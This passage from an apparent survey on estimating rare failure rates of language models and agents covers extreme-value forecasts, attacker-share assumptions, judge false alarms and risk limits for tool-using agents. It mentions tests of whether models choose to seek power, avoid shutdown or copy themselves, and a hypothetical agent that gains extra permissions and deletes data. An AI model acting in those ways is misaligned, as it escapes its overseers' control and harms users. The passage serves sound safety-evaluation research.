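| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely, and 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The extreme-value method underestimated that prompt's risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

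Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which can be computed directly from the model without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. The error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were much higher than in the other tests.

The researchers also tested whether different role instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would make it choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their estimates for the riskiest instruction were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude on single questions. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the model never carried out an action.

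The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a different, much more dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and in that case the ten riskiest prompts in the test provide no evidence that the dangerous kind exists.

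### Choosing the prompts and judging the answers

A car tester can measure how often drivers brake or change lanes, and physics limits what drivers can do. But people can type anything into a language model, and attackers change their prompts in response to its defences. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

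*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption about users explicit by estimating the failure rate, μ, for a stated share of attackers, η. If attacks succeed 1% of the time and ordinary prompts practically never cause a failure, μ is about 0.01η. Changing η from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 therefore lowers μ from 10^-5 to 10^-7, and simulation can't show which share is right.

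The method uses subset simulation with a score based on the activations of a separate safety model. It needs labelled examples of successful attacks to convert this score into a failure probability. When η was at least one in 1,000, its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

Failures are also harder to detect in language models. A program can detect a collision from two positions, but deciding whether an answer is harmful usually takes another language model as a judge. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if their judge scores it at least 0.75 out of 1. As with a monitor's alarms, false alarms from the judge can far outnumber real failures. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 and harmful answers occur once in a million, the estimate of μ is about 100 times too high. More sampling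 would only measure the judge's error rate more precisely. A judge that misses certain kinds of harm makes the estimate too low, and importance weights can't correct for either error.

### Agents that take many steps

Many language models now work as *agents*, which run programs, edit files and use websites over many steps. No published work appears to have estimated a rare failure rate for such agents. *Iterative Unalignment* is motivated by agents but tests only short texts, and the attacks in *SCARCE* are five-turn conversations.

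*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does treat complete runs of tool-using agents, but it limits their average risk instead of estimating a rare failure rate. It takes n past runs, gives each a risk R between 0 and 1 for every possible acceptance threshold, and chooses the highest threshold for which

(1 + ΣR) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable average risk. As in conformal prediction, the past and future runs must be exchangeable, but only as wholes, so each step can depend on earlier ones. Very low limits again take a lot of data: about a million runs, all with zero risk, for a limit of one in a million.

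Longer runs also make weight degeneracy worse. If each token irrelevant to the failure multiplies the average squared weight by 1.001, that average grows by 5% over 50 tokens but by a factor of about 10^43 over 100,000. Splitting avoids these weights, but copying an agent halfway through a task means copying its files, accounts and any other programs it has affected. Such copying is possible in a self-contained simulation but not after the agent has sent a real email.

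*Iterative Unalignment* suggests training the proposal on a necessary step towards the failure. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the proposal could make delete commands more common. Many runs with delete commands would be harmless because the agent lacked the permissions, and the exact failure criterion would exclude them from the estimate. The paper does not test this on an agent.
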